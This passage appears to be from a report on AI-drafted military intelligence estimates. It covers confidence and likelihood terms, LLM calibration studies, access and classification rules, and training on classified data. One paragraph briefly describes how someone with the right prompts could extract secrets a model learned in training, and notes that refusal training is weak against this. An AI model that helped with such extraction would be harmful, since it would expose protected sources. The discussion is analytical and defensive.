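| American terms | Range | British term | Approximate range |
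|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
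| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

The scales differ most just below the middle. An American analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 42 percent should call it unlikely, while a British analyst should call it a realistic possibility. A British officer who reads the American report on his own scale will take "unlikely" to mean about 30 percent. That mistake could matter to anyone whose soldiers face the brigade. A model that retrieves reports from both countries could introduce the same error by copying "unlikely" from an American source into a draft that follows British usage.

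The British definition of likelihood suits capability estimates better than ODNI's because it covers the chance that a statement is true as well as the chance that something will happen. ODNI refers only to events and developments, but an estimate such as "The brigade has at least 70 working tanks" is a statement about the present.

Both countries rate confidence as high, moderate or low. British analysts reach the rating with a tool that has three categories: the information base, the rigor of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. Volatility would weigh against confidence in the five-week-old tank count even if the photograph were perfect. A supporting statement must then give the source of the remaining uncertainty, its effect and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. PHIA, the office of Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, also expects analysts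 to distinguish judgments based on available information from those based only on assumptions, much as ODNI does.

American agencies agree less about the criteria for confidence levels. All put the quality of the sources first, according to a National Intelligence University paper, but some also weigh the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The paper says agencies appear to default to "moderate" for most products, and it questions whether they should keep confidence levels at all. The Director of National Intelligence nevertheless approved the analytic standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on an official intelligence website.

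### How officials use statements of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a single confidence label combines three separate questions: how much of the judgment rests on evidence about this case, how far reasonable analysts could disagree, and how much new information might change the answer.

For the brigade, the answers differ between the two claims. A commander who doubts the tank count might wait, because a new photograph could settle it tomorrow. If he doubts the 72-hour estimate, waiting a day would gain him little and use up a third of the time, because no photograph will show how long the brigade needs to get from its barracks into an attack. "Moderate confidence" covers both claims, so it doesn't help him decide whether to wait.

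Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials respond to these distinctions by surveying 223 people at the National War College, mostly American military officers and civilian security officials. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel. The survey randomly varied the probability in each story by 15 percentage points. For example, some people read that there was a 60 percent chance that the hostages were in a certain compound, and others read that it was 75 percent. The survey also varied whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed with each other, and whether more investigation could change their minds.

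All four variations affected the answers. The clearest pattern was in support for delay, which participants rated on a seven-point scale. When new information could change the assessment, they favored waiting whether the analysts disagreed (5.32) or not (5.19). When new information was unlikely to change it, support for waiting was 5.01 if the analysts disagreed and 4.31 if they mostly agreed. The participants reacted sensibly without special instruction in how to interpret the phrases.

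In a second survey, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their own confidence in each of the three senses on a five-point scale. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time. In a quarter of cases the ratings differed by at least three points, which a single overall label would have hidden.

Both experiments used short invented stories or low-stakes forecasts, so they can't show how large the effects would be in a real crisis. They also tested spelled-out descriptions of confidence rather than the bare word "moderate", so they are better evidence for explaining confidence than for labeling it with a single word.

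### The reader who has only the label

An S-2 who can open the satellite image and the intercept hardly needs the drafter's confidence level. She can see that the image is old, notice the problem with the subtraction and decide for herself how much to trust the count. If the draft is marked "high confidence", she has grounds to object.

The allied officer cannot do any of this, and he is the reader least able to notice when the label is wrong. He sees the label instead of the image, the intercept, the agent's history and the drafter's reasoning. A source summary statement, if the draft has one, would give him some of that information.

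On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump said the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. The next day the DIA issued a report that the strikes had set the program back only a few months, according to two people familiar with it who spoke to the Associated Press (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025). This capability estimate concerned how soon Iran could restart the centrifuges that enrich its uranium, and whether it still had enriched uranium to put in them.

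The DIA's evidence was thin. The Irish Times' *US intelligence report says strikes on Iran did not destroy two nuclear sites despite Trump claims* (2025) reports that the agency worked from a preliminary damage assessment by US Central Command. Deseret News (2025) reports that it relied mainly on satellite images, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) adds that the information dated from about a day and a half after the attack.

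Officials described the report to journalists anonymously, and the argument turned to how it was labeled. On Wednesday, the president cast doubt on the intelligence but still called the damage severe (Lonsdorf and Shivaram, 2025, *Trump says early report on damage to Iran’s nuclear program was inconclusive*). At a press conference on Thursday, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not deny the DIA's findings but stressed that they were "preliminary" and "low-confidence" (Military Times, 2025, *Hegseth defends Iran strike after initial report doubted its effect*).

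Hegseth quoted the low-confidence label accurately. A senior DIA official had used the same words in Nextgov's *US strikes didn’t fully wipe Iran nuclear program, early intel assessment says* (2025). Low confidence in "a few months" means that the basis for the estimate is weak, so the true delay could be longer or shorter than the DIA thought, but it is not evidence for "obliterated".

The public also had nothing to compare the label with. Fortune reported that the White House pointed to a statement from Israel's atomic energy commission, and Just Security reported that Hegseth cited CIA, Israeli and international reports that the damage was severe. If those judgments had confidence levels, press accounts of the argument did not mention them. An agency that admits its evidence is weak can lose such an argument to one that states no confidence level, so a cautious drafter has an incentive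 to write "moderate" next time.

Giving the whole report a single confidence label made the problem worse. ODNI attaches confidence to particular judgments. A satellite image can show collapsed buildings, but most of each Iranian facility was deep underground, so the DIA may have had good grounds for what it wrote about the surface and poor grounds for its estimate of the delay.

The official's explanation was more useful than the label. The official said that nobody from the DIA had yet been able to examine the sites, and that doing so would give the best indication of the damage. A reader with no clearance could work out from this why the estimate was shaky and what kind of evidence might change it.

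### Where a model's "moderate confidence" comes from

A DIA official could explain why confidence was low because people had weighed the evidence. When a model writes "moderate confidence" at the end of the brigade estimate, there are three possible explanations for the phrase.

**The model may have summarized the sources.** The label "moderate" then reflects the age, quality and agreement of the documents the model received, which is what a reader would like it to mean.

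**The model may have copied the label from a source.** If a retrieved DIA report gives "moderate confidence" for a judgment about fuel, the model can attach that phrase to the 72-hour figure, which the DIA never assessed. Even a label copied to the right judgment may be out of date or come from an agency that uses different criteria.

The model may have written "moderate confidence" because intelligence assessments often contain the phrase. If human analysts default to "moderate", a model trained on their work can learn to do the same, and the label would then appear whatever the sources were like.

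A reader can't tell these apart by reading the finished text, and asking the model only produces more text. Someone who controls the system can find out by changing one thing in the retrieved documents and rerunning the request.

| Change to the documents | If the model summarizes | If it copies | If it follows habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the old image with one from this morning, leaving all labels alone | Confidence in the tank count rises | No change | No change |
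| Change "moderate" to "low" in a retrieved report, leaving its evidence alone | Little or no change | Confidence falls | No change |

The tester should run each version several times, because a model's wording varies between runs. A real system may partly weigh the evidence and partly copy an old label. If its label changes a little when the evidence improves but a lot when someone edits an old label, the system is mostly copying.

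Some research suggests that models give confidence figures out of habit. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, that gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time whether they were right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a signal inside several models that tracked their accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. The two scored below 0.04 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction.

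The same researchers then read the internal signal and adjusted the stated confidence to fit it, which improved the match between confidence and accuracy four- to sevenfold. An agency that runs a model on its own computers could try this. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as an online service often don't provide.

### What an informative label is worth

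A label can be useful even if nobody knows how the model arrived at it, as long as judgments marked "high" turn out right more often than those marked "low". In an invented example, two systems have each written 200 unhedged statements about enemy units, half marked high and half low.

| System | Right when marked high | Right when marked low | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 70% |
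| B | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 70% |

The systems are equally accurate, so a buyer who compared only their accuracy would not see that only A's labels are informative.

Suppose a commander gains one day when he relies on a statement that is right and loses three days when he relies on one that is wrong. Relying on a statement then gains him time on average only if it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right. If he relies on A's high-confidence statements and ignores the rest, he gains 85 days and loses 45, for a net gain of 40. If he does the same with B, he gains 70 and loses 90. He does best to ignore all 200 of B's statements, although 140 of them are true.

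Small samples can hide the difference. If an agency could check only five statements under each label, B's high-confidence group would, by luck, contain at least two more correct statements than its low-confidence group about 15 percent of the time. With 20 under each label, a lead as large as A's would appear by luck only about 3 percent of the time. That many checked statements is easy to get from news quizzes but hard to get from capability estimates, because events seldom confirm or refute them.

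The comparison also has to account for likelihood. Well-founded judgments that something has a roughly even chance should come true about half the time, so that rate doesn't mean high confidence in them was misplaced. An agency whose system uses the likelihood scale should therefore compare high-confidence and low-confidence judgments only when they have the same likelihood term.

### What number a model means by "likely"

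Likelihood terms help only if the writer and reader attach similar numbers to them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do and gave nearly the same values as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Their numbers for the other expressions were generally higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51 percent and people at 37. People also disagree with each other about that word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50. Neither the American nor the British scale includes it, so a checker who finds "the brigade could possibly attack" should ask for a term from one of those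 scales.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the same model to turn its word back into a number. Most models returned a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. A drafting system can avoid this problem if the model supplies a percentage and ordinary software picks the term from the official table. The word will then match the percentage, though the percentage may still be wrong.

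Probability words are easier to interpret when they appear without context. The same researchers cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, in which models assigned an expression a higher probability when it came with a statement they rated as true. A model trained on years of articles about a powerful enemy army might therefore interpret an analyst's "likely" as a higher probability than the analyst intended.

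### Does stated confidence track accuracy?

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether a model's hedging words reveal when it is wrong. They assigned each of 115 expressions a number based on an average of 336 human ratings, and used these numbers to convert the words in two models' answers into degrees of confidence. They then measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level. On this measure, counting ties as half, the invented system A would score about 0.68 and system B exactly 0.5.

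The models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, did better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where its wrong answers tended to sound more confident than its right ones. Duan and colleagues got better results when they replaced the human numbers with ones fitted to the model's own record of right and wrong answers. An agency could likewise work out how often judgments labelled "moderate" in its own system's drafts have proved right, if it had enough drafts with known outcomes.

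Asking for a percentage avoids the problem of interpreting words, but the percentage can be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 models from 2025 or earlier. Their stated confidence averaged 88 percent, but 79 percent of their answers were correct. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. When they guessed a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of being right at 34 percent but were right less than 10 percent of the time. A judgment about an unfamiliar brigade, based on thin reporting, is more like the hard questions.

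Models that reason at length before answering gave confidence levels much closer to their actual scores than ordinary chat models did. On the full set of lifespan questions, the reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5 percent and their average score was 54.2. For ordinary chat models, the figures were 66.5 and 52.8.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that gives an answer 90 percent is charged 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and lower averages are better. Guessing at random among four options, and admitting it by stating 25 percent each time, scores 0.1875.

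Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the admitted guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest in the test. A recent release date therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence figures are good. All these models now have successors, and an agency would have to test the model it uses.

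One part of the test resembles the problem of the 72 hours. Fifty questions had answers that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models generally lowered their confidence to 25 percent on these questions. That is encouraging, but each question had four options, so the right confidence for a guess was obvious. A model that has no report on how fast a brigade can move has no such default.

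Human judgment of likelihood is not an especially high standard for a machine to beat. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzes more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 countries. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time. Two minutes of training reduced this overconfidence significantly. But these were quick survey answers, and finished intelligence may be better. The article also cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes in which 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit were, if anything, underconfident.

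None of the model tests measured analytic confidence in ODNI's sense. When AI researchers write "confidence", they usually mean the probability that an answer is correct, which is closer to what an intelligence analyst calls likelihood. A model could give accurate probabilities on every test question and still attach "high confidence" to an estimate that rests on one agent's reporting. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, describes a fuller standard in which readers can trace every claim, confidence levels are calibrated, disagreements between sources are visible and an analyst reviews the result. The review found no paper in which a language model system met the whole standard.

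A report on British decision-makers, *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, recommends that PHIA develop guidance and standard terms for this purpose. It also found that decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-enriched intelligence when non-AI sources supported it. Until that guidance exists, an agency could have its system leave the confidence level blank, so that the reviewing analyst has to choose one and give the reason for it.

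## When the model and the reader have access to different sources

An S-2 and an allied officer may read the same estimate of an enemy brigade but have access to different reports. The model that drafted the estimate could search only the collections of reports someone had connected it to. Its access may differ from that of both the analyst who asked for the draft and the officer who has to act on it, and the finished text seldom shows the difference.

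### Four cases in one estimate

A given report may be available to both the model and the reader, only the model, only the reader, or neither. These cases apply to individual reports, not whole drafts, so one sentence about the brigade can involve all four.

| Who has access | Example | Likely error | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The satellite image | The draft presents an old count as current | The reader, by opening the image |
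| Only the reader | The intercept, if the model searches only public material | The draft omits the eight broken tanks | The reader, if she knows that the model lacked the intercept |
| Only the model | The intercept, if the reader is outside its compartment | The draft misreports the call | A reviewer inside the compartment |
| Neither | The time needed to attack | The model supplies a figure from its training | Someone who knows what the agencies have collected |

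**Both have access.** If she has time, the S-2 can open the image, count the tanks and read the date. She can catch a draft that misreports the image, but not a mistake that she and the model would both make, such as counting ten inflatable decoys as tanks.

**Only the reader has access.** Suppose a commercial company took the satellite image, and the model can search only public material. It might write:

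> The brigade has 83 tanks at its barracks and has recently returned from an exercise.

The draft leaves out the eight tanks waiting for engines, and nothing in it shows that the model had no access to that information. The draft would be worse if it added that there were no reports of maintenance problems. That would be true of the news but not of everything the Americans know.

An analyst inside the compartment knows about the eight tanks, but she also has to know whether the draft has already allowed for them. If it gives 83 and she assumes that the model had the intercept, she will leave a figure that is eight too high. If it gives 75 because the model did have the intercept, and she assumes otherwise, she will subtract eight again and get 67. (Both sums take the old count at face value and assume that the broken tanks are among the 83.) A line at the top of the draft would prevent either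 mistake:

> This draft uses public sources only. The system could not search classified reporting.

The line describes the system and not the enemy, so it gives away very little.

**Only the model has access.** A model with wide access might write that the brigade has "about 75 working tanks". The S-2 can find the 83 tanks in the image but not the reason for the lower figure. If the repair officers had actually said that eight tanks had just received their engines, the model would have been wrong to subtract them, and the S-2 couldn't tell. An analyst with access to the compartment could spot the error in a minute, but only if someone sent her the draft.

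Human analysts have always written for readers with less access than they have. An analyst who has read an intercept usually knows that her reader hasn't, so she can word her estimate accordingly or answer questions about it by phone. A drafting system accounts for the reader's access only if its designers built it to.

**Neither has access.** Perhaps nobody has ever timed the brigade, or perhaps an agent once watched it take nine days to leave its barracks and his report is in a compartment that neither the model nor the S-2 can search. In both cases the draft would give the same 72 hours, and her own search would find nothing. Only someone with wider access, such as a member of an agency's review board, could find out which is true. Until someone does, the figure may stay in the estimate because nobody who reads the draft has a report that contradicts it.

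### What Directive 505 requires

Intelligence agencies have rules for some of these situations. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, covers AI that the agencies develop, buy or use. The Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, signed it on 17 January 2025. Five of its requirements affect who can check a machine-drafted estimate, and each has a qualification.

| Requirement | Qualification |
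|---|---|
| If an AI could reveal classified data, its output takes the highest classification and most restrictive markings of all the data it has encountered | Staff may mark a particular output differently if established classification guidance warrants it |
| Data must remain traceable from the AI's inputs to its outputs | "To the maximum extent practicable" |
| AI must carry forward the handling rules of the data it analyzes | "As appropriate and feasible" |
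| Recipients must learn that AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive | Unless operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it |
| The design of an AI must let staff follow analytic standards, including Directives 203 and 206 | "When relevant" |

The rule on telling recipients gives the allied officer only limited help. A watermark, which ODNI gives as an example, would show him that AI was used but not which reports it searched. The exception to the rule is reasonable in some cases. For instance, a note that software had summarized 40,000 phone calls would reveal to the enemy how many calls the Americans were collecting.

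Under the same directive, staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge its findings and reject or replace them when appropriate. The S-2 could reject the figure of 75 tanks, but without the intercept she could hardly challenge it in detail.

ODNI also applies the "responsibility to provide" to the data an AI receives and to what it produces. Exemptions from discovery still hold, so a report that an agency withholds from the S-2's search may also be unavailable to the model that drafts for her.

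The directive applies to intelligence agencies. A combat brigade isn't one, so the directive probably doesn't cover an S-2 who uses a Pentagon chatbot to draft for her own commander. It does cover a DIA analyst who uses the same chatbot for intelligence work, because the exemption for AI supplied by an agency's parent department excludes intelligence uses.

### Is the directive still in force?

The administration that took office three days after Haines signed the directive kept it but amended it. The amendment ended the ODNI diversity chief's role in enforcing the rules and left the rules on marking, tracing and notice unchanged.

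In the directive, ODNI tied its risk rules and impact assessments to National Security Memorandum 25, a presidential memorandum on AI from October 2024. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026. The marking rule does not refer to the memorandum, so the rescission does not obviously affect it. The new memorandum is mainly meant to make agencies move faster on AI. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it directs ODNI and the FBI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies.

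Under the directive, a chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies is also supposed to write guidelines for judging whether a model could reveal classified data. In July 2026 it was unclear whether anyone held that post, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. The House Intelligence Committee's bill would create the post by law. In March, ODNI listed a policy framework, governance and standards for AI adoption among its ongoing work, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Claims Progress in Largest-Ever IC Tech Modernization*.

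It is unclear from these accounts whether agencies still follow Directive 505, though none reports that ODNI has withdrawn it. Even if ODNI replaces the directive, the problem that the marking rule addresses will remain, because a model that has taken in secrets may repeat them.

### How the highest marking shuts out checkers

Under the marking rule, each agency's chief AI officer must first determine whether a given AI has "the reasonable potential to reveal or recreate classified data". If it does, everything it writes gets the highest marking by default. Otherwise, staff classify its output as they would comparable work done without AI.

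If an agency puts one of its models in the second group, the default marking depends on what that model has encountered, regardless of what a particular sentence contains.

| What the model has encountered | Default marking on everything it writes | Who may read the output |
|---|---|---|
| The news item and the commercial image | Unclassified | Anyone |
| The same, plus the agent's report | Secret, originator-controlled | Cleared readers the agent's agency agrees to |
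| The same, plus the intercept | Top Secret, compartmented and originator-controlled | Only those readers who are also in the compartment |

In the last row, even "The brigade has returned from an exercise" would be Top Secret, although it comes from a regional news site that the allied officer could read on his phone.

The rule makes sense because nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether the model drew on a secret report. Even a bland phrase may come straight from the intercept. But the marking keeps the draft from people who could correct it, such as the S-2, who may have watched this brigade for years, and the allied officer, whose patrols may have seen its tanks yesterday. The remaining readers would be a small group who have been using the same restricted reports, much like the CIA weapons analysts who defended Curveball.

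Before staff can use the exception for a particular output, they have to work out which reports the text depends on. This is fairly easy with a retrieval system if its log shows that the model received only the news item. But if the model was trained on the intercepts, no log can show that a sentence doesn't depend on them. The exception is therefore easiest to use with models that weren't trained on the intercepts, which are also the least likely to need it.

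ODNI also leaves open what counts as being "exposed" to data. A model that reads the intercept for one request and keeps nothing has been exposed to it in some sense, but the risk of revealing it ends with the session. Chief AI officers at different agencies may disagree about whether such a system can reveal the intercept later, so the same sentence could be marked differently depending on which agency's computer produced it.

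The Pentagon now wants AI to help with classification marking. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of tools developed by the Air Force, to start within six months (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If the trial succeeds, the system will become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions. In a notice, the Air Force had complained of high error rates and frequent over-classification under the current methods.

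Such a tool might release the sentence about the exercise in seconds, but it could also release something it shouldn't, faster than any clerk. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at CNAS, raised that risk with Lawrence, though he also thought automation could reduce mislabeling. He warned too that an adversary could piece together a secret from several declassified facts, which a tool marking one sentence at a time would easily miss.

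### When harmless facts add up to a secret

Unclassified facts can reveal a secret when someone combines them. Officials may then classify the combination, which is known as classification by compilation. ODNI lists this among the matters to consider when classifying an AI and its output.

Suppose an allied officer receives an American draft of the brigade estimate that gives "about 75 working tanks" and leaves out all mention of the intercept. He buys the commercial image, counts 83 tanks, and concludes that the Americans know of about eight that are out of action. If he tells a careless colleague, the enemy may find out and suspect that its talk about engines was intercepted. A range of 70 to 80 would hide the intercept better than "about 75", but it would also keep an honest checker from seeing the reasoning.

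Dates can be just as revealing. Suppose three unclassified summaries mention images taken on 2 May, 18 May and 3 June. Each date alone reveals little, but together they suggest a photograph every 16 days, so the enemy could hide his tanks on 19 June. A table of 20 brigades with the date of each one's last tank count would be even more useful to him, because it would show which parts of his army the Americans had not seen recently.

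A checker needs the date of each count to see how old it is. But a well-sourced table of 20 brigades may be classified higher than any of its lines, so fewer people will be able to check it.

Language models make compilation easier because they can collect facts from thousands of documents and put them in a table within seconds. Reviewers can't compare every combination of facts, since even twenty facts make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, most of them meaningless. A reviewer has to know what the enemy would find useful, and she may need access to a secret to recognize that the table reveals it.

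### Searching only what the user may read

The most common technical solution is to filter retrieval by the user's permissions. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon's most*, describes companies that build such systems around commercial models for the American military and intelligence agencies. If the S-2 asked such a system about the brigade, it would look up which reports she may read and search only those. These systems often erase the question and answer when the session ends.

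The system has to check the reader's permissions before it searches. Suppose it searched everything, kept the five best matches and only then removed three that she wasn't allowed to see. She would get an answer based on two reports, and she might infer from the short list that hidden ones exist. If the system filters first, her answer is based on the five best reports she is allowed to read, and she gets no hint about the others.

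Such a filter keeps the model from drawing on sources its user isn't allowed to read. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives German the example of an analyst on Iraq who shouldn't see agents' reports on Chinese military technology. If everyone's assistant had been trained on all of an agency's secrets, Raymond says, "compartmentalization goes out the window". His company sells part of the solution, so he benefits if the problem sounds serious, but he describes it correctly. German gives no figures on how often the filters fail.

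Erasing the session protects secrets but can make checking harder, because it may also erase the log of retrieved passages. Directive 505 requires agencies to be able to audit their AI, so they need to keep that log where the model can't search it and only authorized reviewers can open it.

The filter usually applies the permissions of the person who requests the draft, who may not be the person who reads it. If an analyst with access to the compartment requests the estimate and sends it to the S-2, the model has again had access to sources that its reader can't see. Filtering by the reader's permissions would prevent this, but the system would then write different estimates for readers with different permissions. The analyst's estimate would list 75 working tanks, and the S-2's would list 83. A commander who received both might think his two advisers disagreed about the enemy, when the estimates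 differed only because the system was allowed to read different sources for each adviser.

AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, complicate the filter further. The DIA is updating its chatbot, ChatDIA, to work with agents, and plans to connect agents to its older data before giving them specific missions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*. Kinney, the agency's chief AI officer, said that how agents will interact still needs work. If an agent that is allowed to search the compartment passes a summary to one that isn't, the second agent has the contents of the intercept without having opened it, so the restrictions on the intercept would have to apply to the summary too.

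### A model for each classification level

An agency can also run a separate copy of a model on each network, so that no copy receives reports classified above its network's level. This makes the highest-marking rule much less of a nuisance, because nothing the Secret copy writes needs a classification above Secret unless the text reveals something more sensitive by compilation.

Running a separate model for each classification level works less well for compartments. With ten compartments, a person could have any of 1,024 combinations of access, including none, and no agency will run 1,024 models. The agency would still need permission filters within the Top Secret network.

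Separate copies of the model at each classification level also draw on different sources. The unclassified copy would count 83 tanks, the Secret copy would add the agent's report on fuel, and only the Top Secret copy could add the repair officers' call. All three estimates could be equally polished, so an officer who usually works on one network may not realize how different the estimate on another would be.

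Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon runs commercial models both on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform for unclassified work, with varying suppliers and security levels. One official who uses GenAI.mil told her that staff may not bring in a product they haven't run through AI at least once. If other offices applied that rule to estimates of enemy forces, an unclassified model would be rewriting text without access to the secret reporting. It could remove a caveat whose importance only that reporting would show.

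The model on a given network can also change quickly. By September 2026 about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified systems had switched from Anthropic's models to other companies', according to the official in charge. Tests of the old model's drafts are weak evidence about the new model's drafts, so an agency would have to repeat the tests on each network after every switch. It may not know far in advance when a switch will happen. When the Pentagon announced agreements in May to bring more companies' models onto classified networks, it did not say when the models would be available (Breaking Defense, 2026).

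### Training a model on classified data

With retrieval, secret reports stay in a store where an agency can control who searches them, whereas training a model on the reports puts some of their contents into the model itself.

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays the report, a copy of a model would learn from the data in an accredited data center, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of it. Company employees would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon would first test how well such models performed with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department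 reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* also treats the plan as reported and not confirmed.

Up to then, the models on classified networks could read secret documents but were not trained on them. It isn't clear whether that has changed. Vincent describes the models on GenAI.mil in September as "government-tuned", but she does not specify what data was used.

Such training could help because intercepted calls are full of slang, nicknames for equipment and half-finished sentences. A model that had learned from thousands of these calls might understand the repair officers better than one trained on the internet. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German as a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much", but with too little it can't do its job.

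A model trained on secret files may also reveal them. German writes that an outsider with the right prompts could extract the contents of any confidential file the model learned from. The danger is probably greatest for passages that recur in the training data, since models tend to reproduce those most readily, and intelligence reports often repeat one another. Developers can train a model to refuse certain questions, but this works only if the model detects what the user is trying to get. A search filter avoids this weakness by keeping the forbidden report from the model.

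Training creates a different problem for the checker. Suppose the model has learned from several hundred intercepted calls about this enemy's tanks, and writes:

> About a tenth of the brigade's tanks are usually waiting for engines.

The estimate may well be right, and eight tanks out of 83 is about a tenth. But the word "usually" comes from combining hundreds of calls, and there may be no report that contains it. Directive 206 requires an endnote here, and a drafting system might attach last week's intercept because the numbers match. A reviewer with access to the compartment would open it, find the eight tanks and perhaps approve the sentence, although one call can't show what is usual. Directive 505 requires agencies to keep outputs traceable as far as practicable, but very little tracing is practicable for a sentence like this one.

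An agency could reduce the problem by training the model to develop its skills and having it retrieve the facts. The model would learn from old intercepts how repair officers talk, but it would have to take every figure from a retrieved report or label it as an assumption. Testers could check this by removing the retrieved reports and asking the same question again. If the model still writes that a tenth of the tanks are waiting for engines, the figure probably came from its training.

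Withdrawn reports would be harder to deal with. When the CIA withdrew Curveball's reporting in May 2004, its analysts had to stop using about 100 reports. If a model retrieved those reports from a database, a technician could delete them and the next draft about Iraq would not use them. If the model had learned from them in training, the agency would probably have to retrain it without them. Otherwise it might keep mentioning mobile weapons factories, and a reader who asked for the source would find no such report on file.

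## Checking without the underlying reporting

An allied officer who has the brigade estimate but none of the reports behind it can still test the draft's arithmetic, compare the draft with older estimates, look for the brigade in public sources and find out how often the same system has been right before. He can also ask someone with access to check the draft against the reports. That usually takes longest, but it is the only way to find out whether the draft matches the intercept.

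### Testing the draft against itself

The cheapest check needs only the draft and a pencil. Suppose the full draft behind the one-sentence estimate also contains these statements:

- The brigade has three battalions of 31 tanks each, plus one command tank.
- Its 2nd Battalion has 34 working tanks.
- It would go to the border by rail, on one train a day with 25 tanks per train, and the journey takes a day.

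Three battalions of 31 tanks and a command tank make 94, which matches the brigade's full establishment. A battalion of 34 doesn't fit unless it has borrowed some tanks. The train schedule is a bigger problem. About 75 working tanks need three trains, so the last train leaves 48 hours after the first and arrives after 72, and its tanks still have to be unloaded. The brigade's infantry, guns and fuel trucks need trains as well. Either the trains run more often than the draft states, the brigade would attack with only some of its tanks, or 72 hours is too short. The officer can't tell which, but he can send back that specific question.

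A contradiction proves that something in a draft is wrong, but a draft without contradictions may still be false throughout. The imaginary divisions of 1944 were consistent with one another because the same planners had invented them all. A language model also tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, so an early mistake about the number of battalions can affect every later calculation.

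Asking the system to draft the estimate again is a weak test if the answers agree, because a figure of 72 hours in all ten drafts may come from the same assumption in the model's training. A wide spread, such as two days to nine, is more useful to the officer because it shows that the retrieved documents don't determine the answer.

### Comparing the draft with earlier estimates

Suppose an estimate from the spring was that the same brigade would need six days before it could attack. The officer should ask what new reporting has arrived since then. If an agency has watched the brigade load its trains in half the time, the change makes sense. If nothing has arrived, the drafter has changed an assumption or the meaning of "able to attack", or the agency has changed its model.

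An agency can check whether a new model is responsible for a changed estimate by giving it the documents its predecessor used in the spring. If the new model writes "72 hours" where the old one wrote "six days", the shorter estimate may reflect the change of software rather than a change in the enemy. The Pentagon quickly switched suppliers on its classified networks, so this test is worth running routinely.

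The officer should be equally suspicious when a draft agrees with earlier estimates, because the later ones may have copied the figure from those before them, as MACV's reports did with the number of enemy irregulars. Comparing the estimates shows him where to ask questions, but not which estimate was right.

### Looking for the brigade in public

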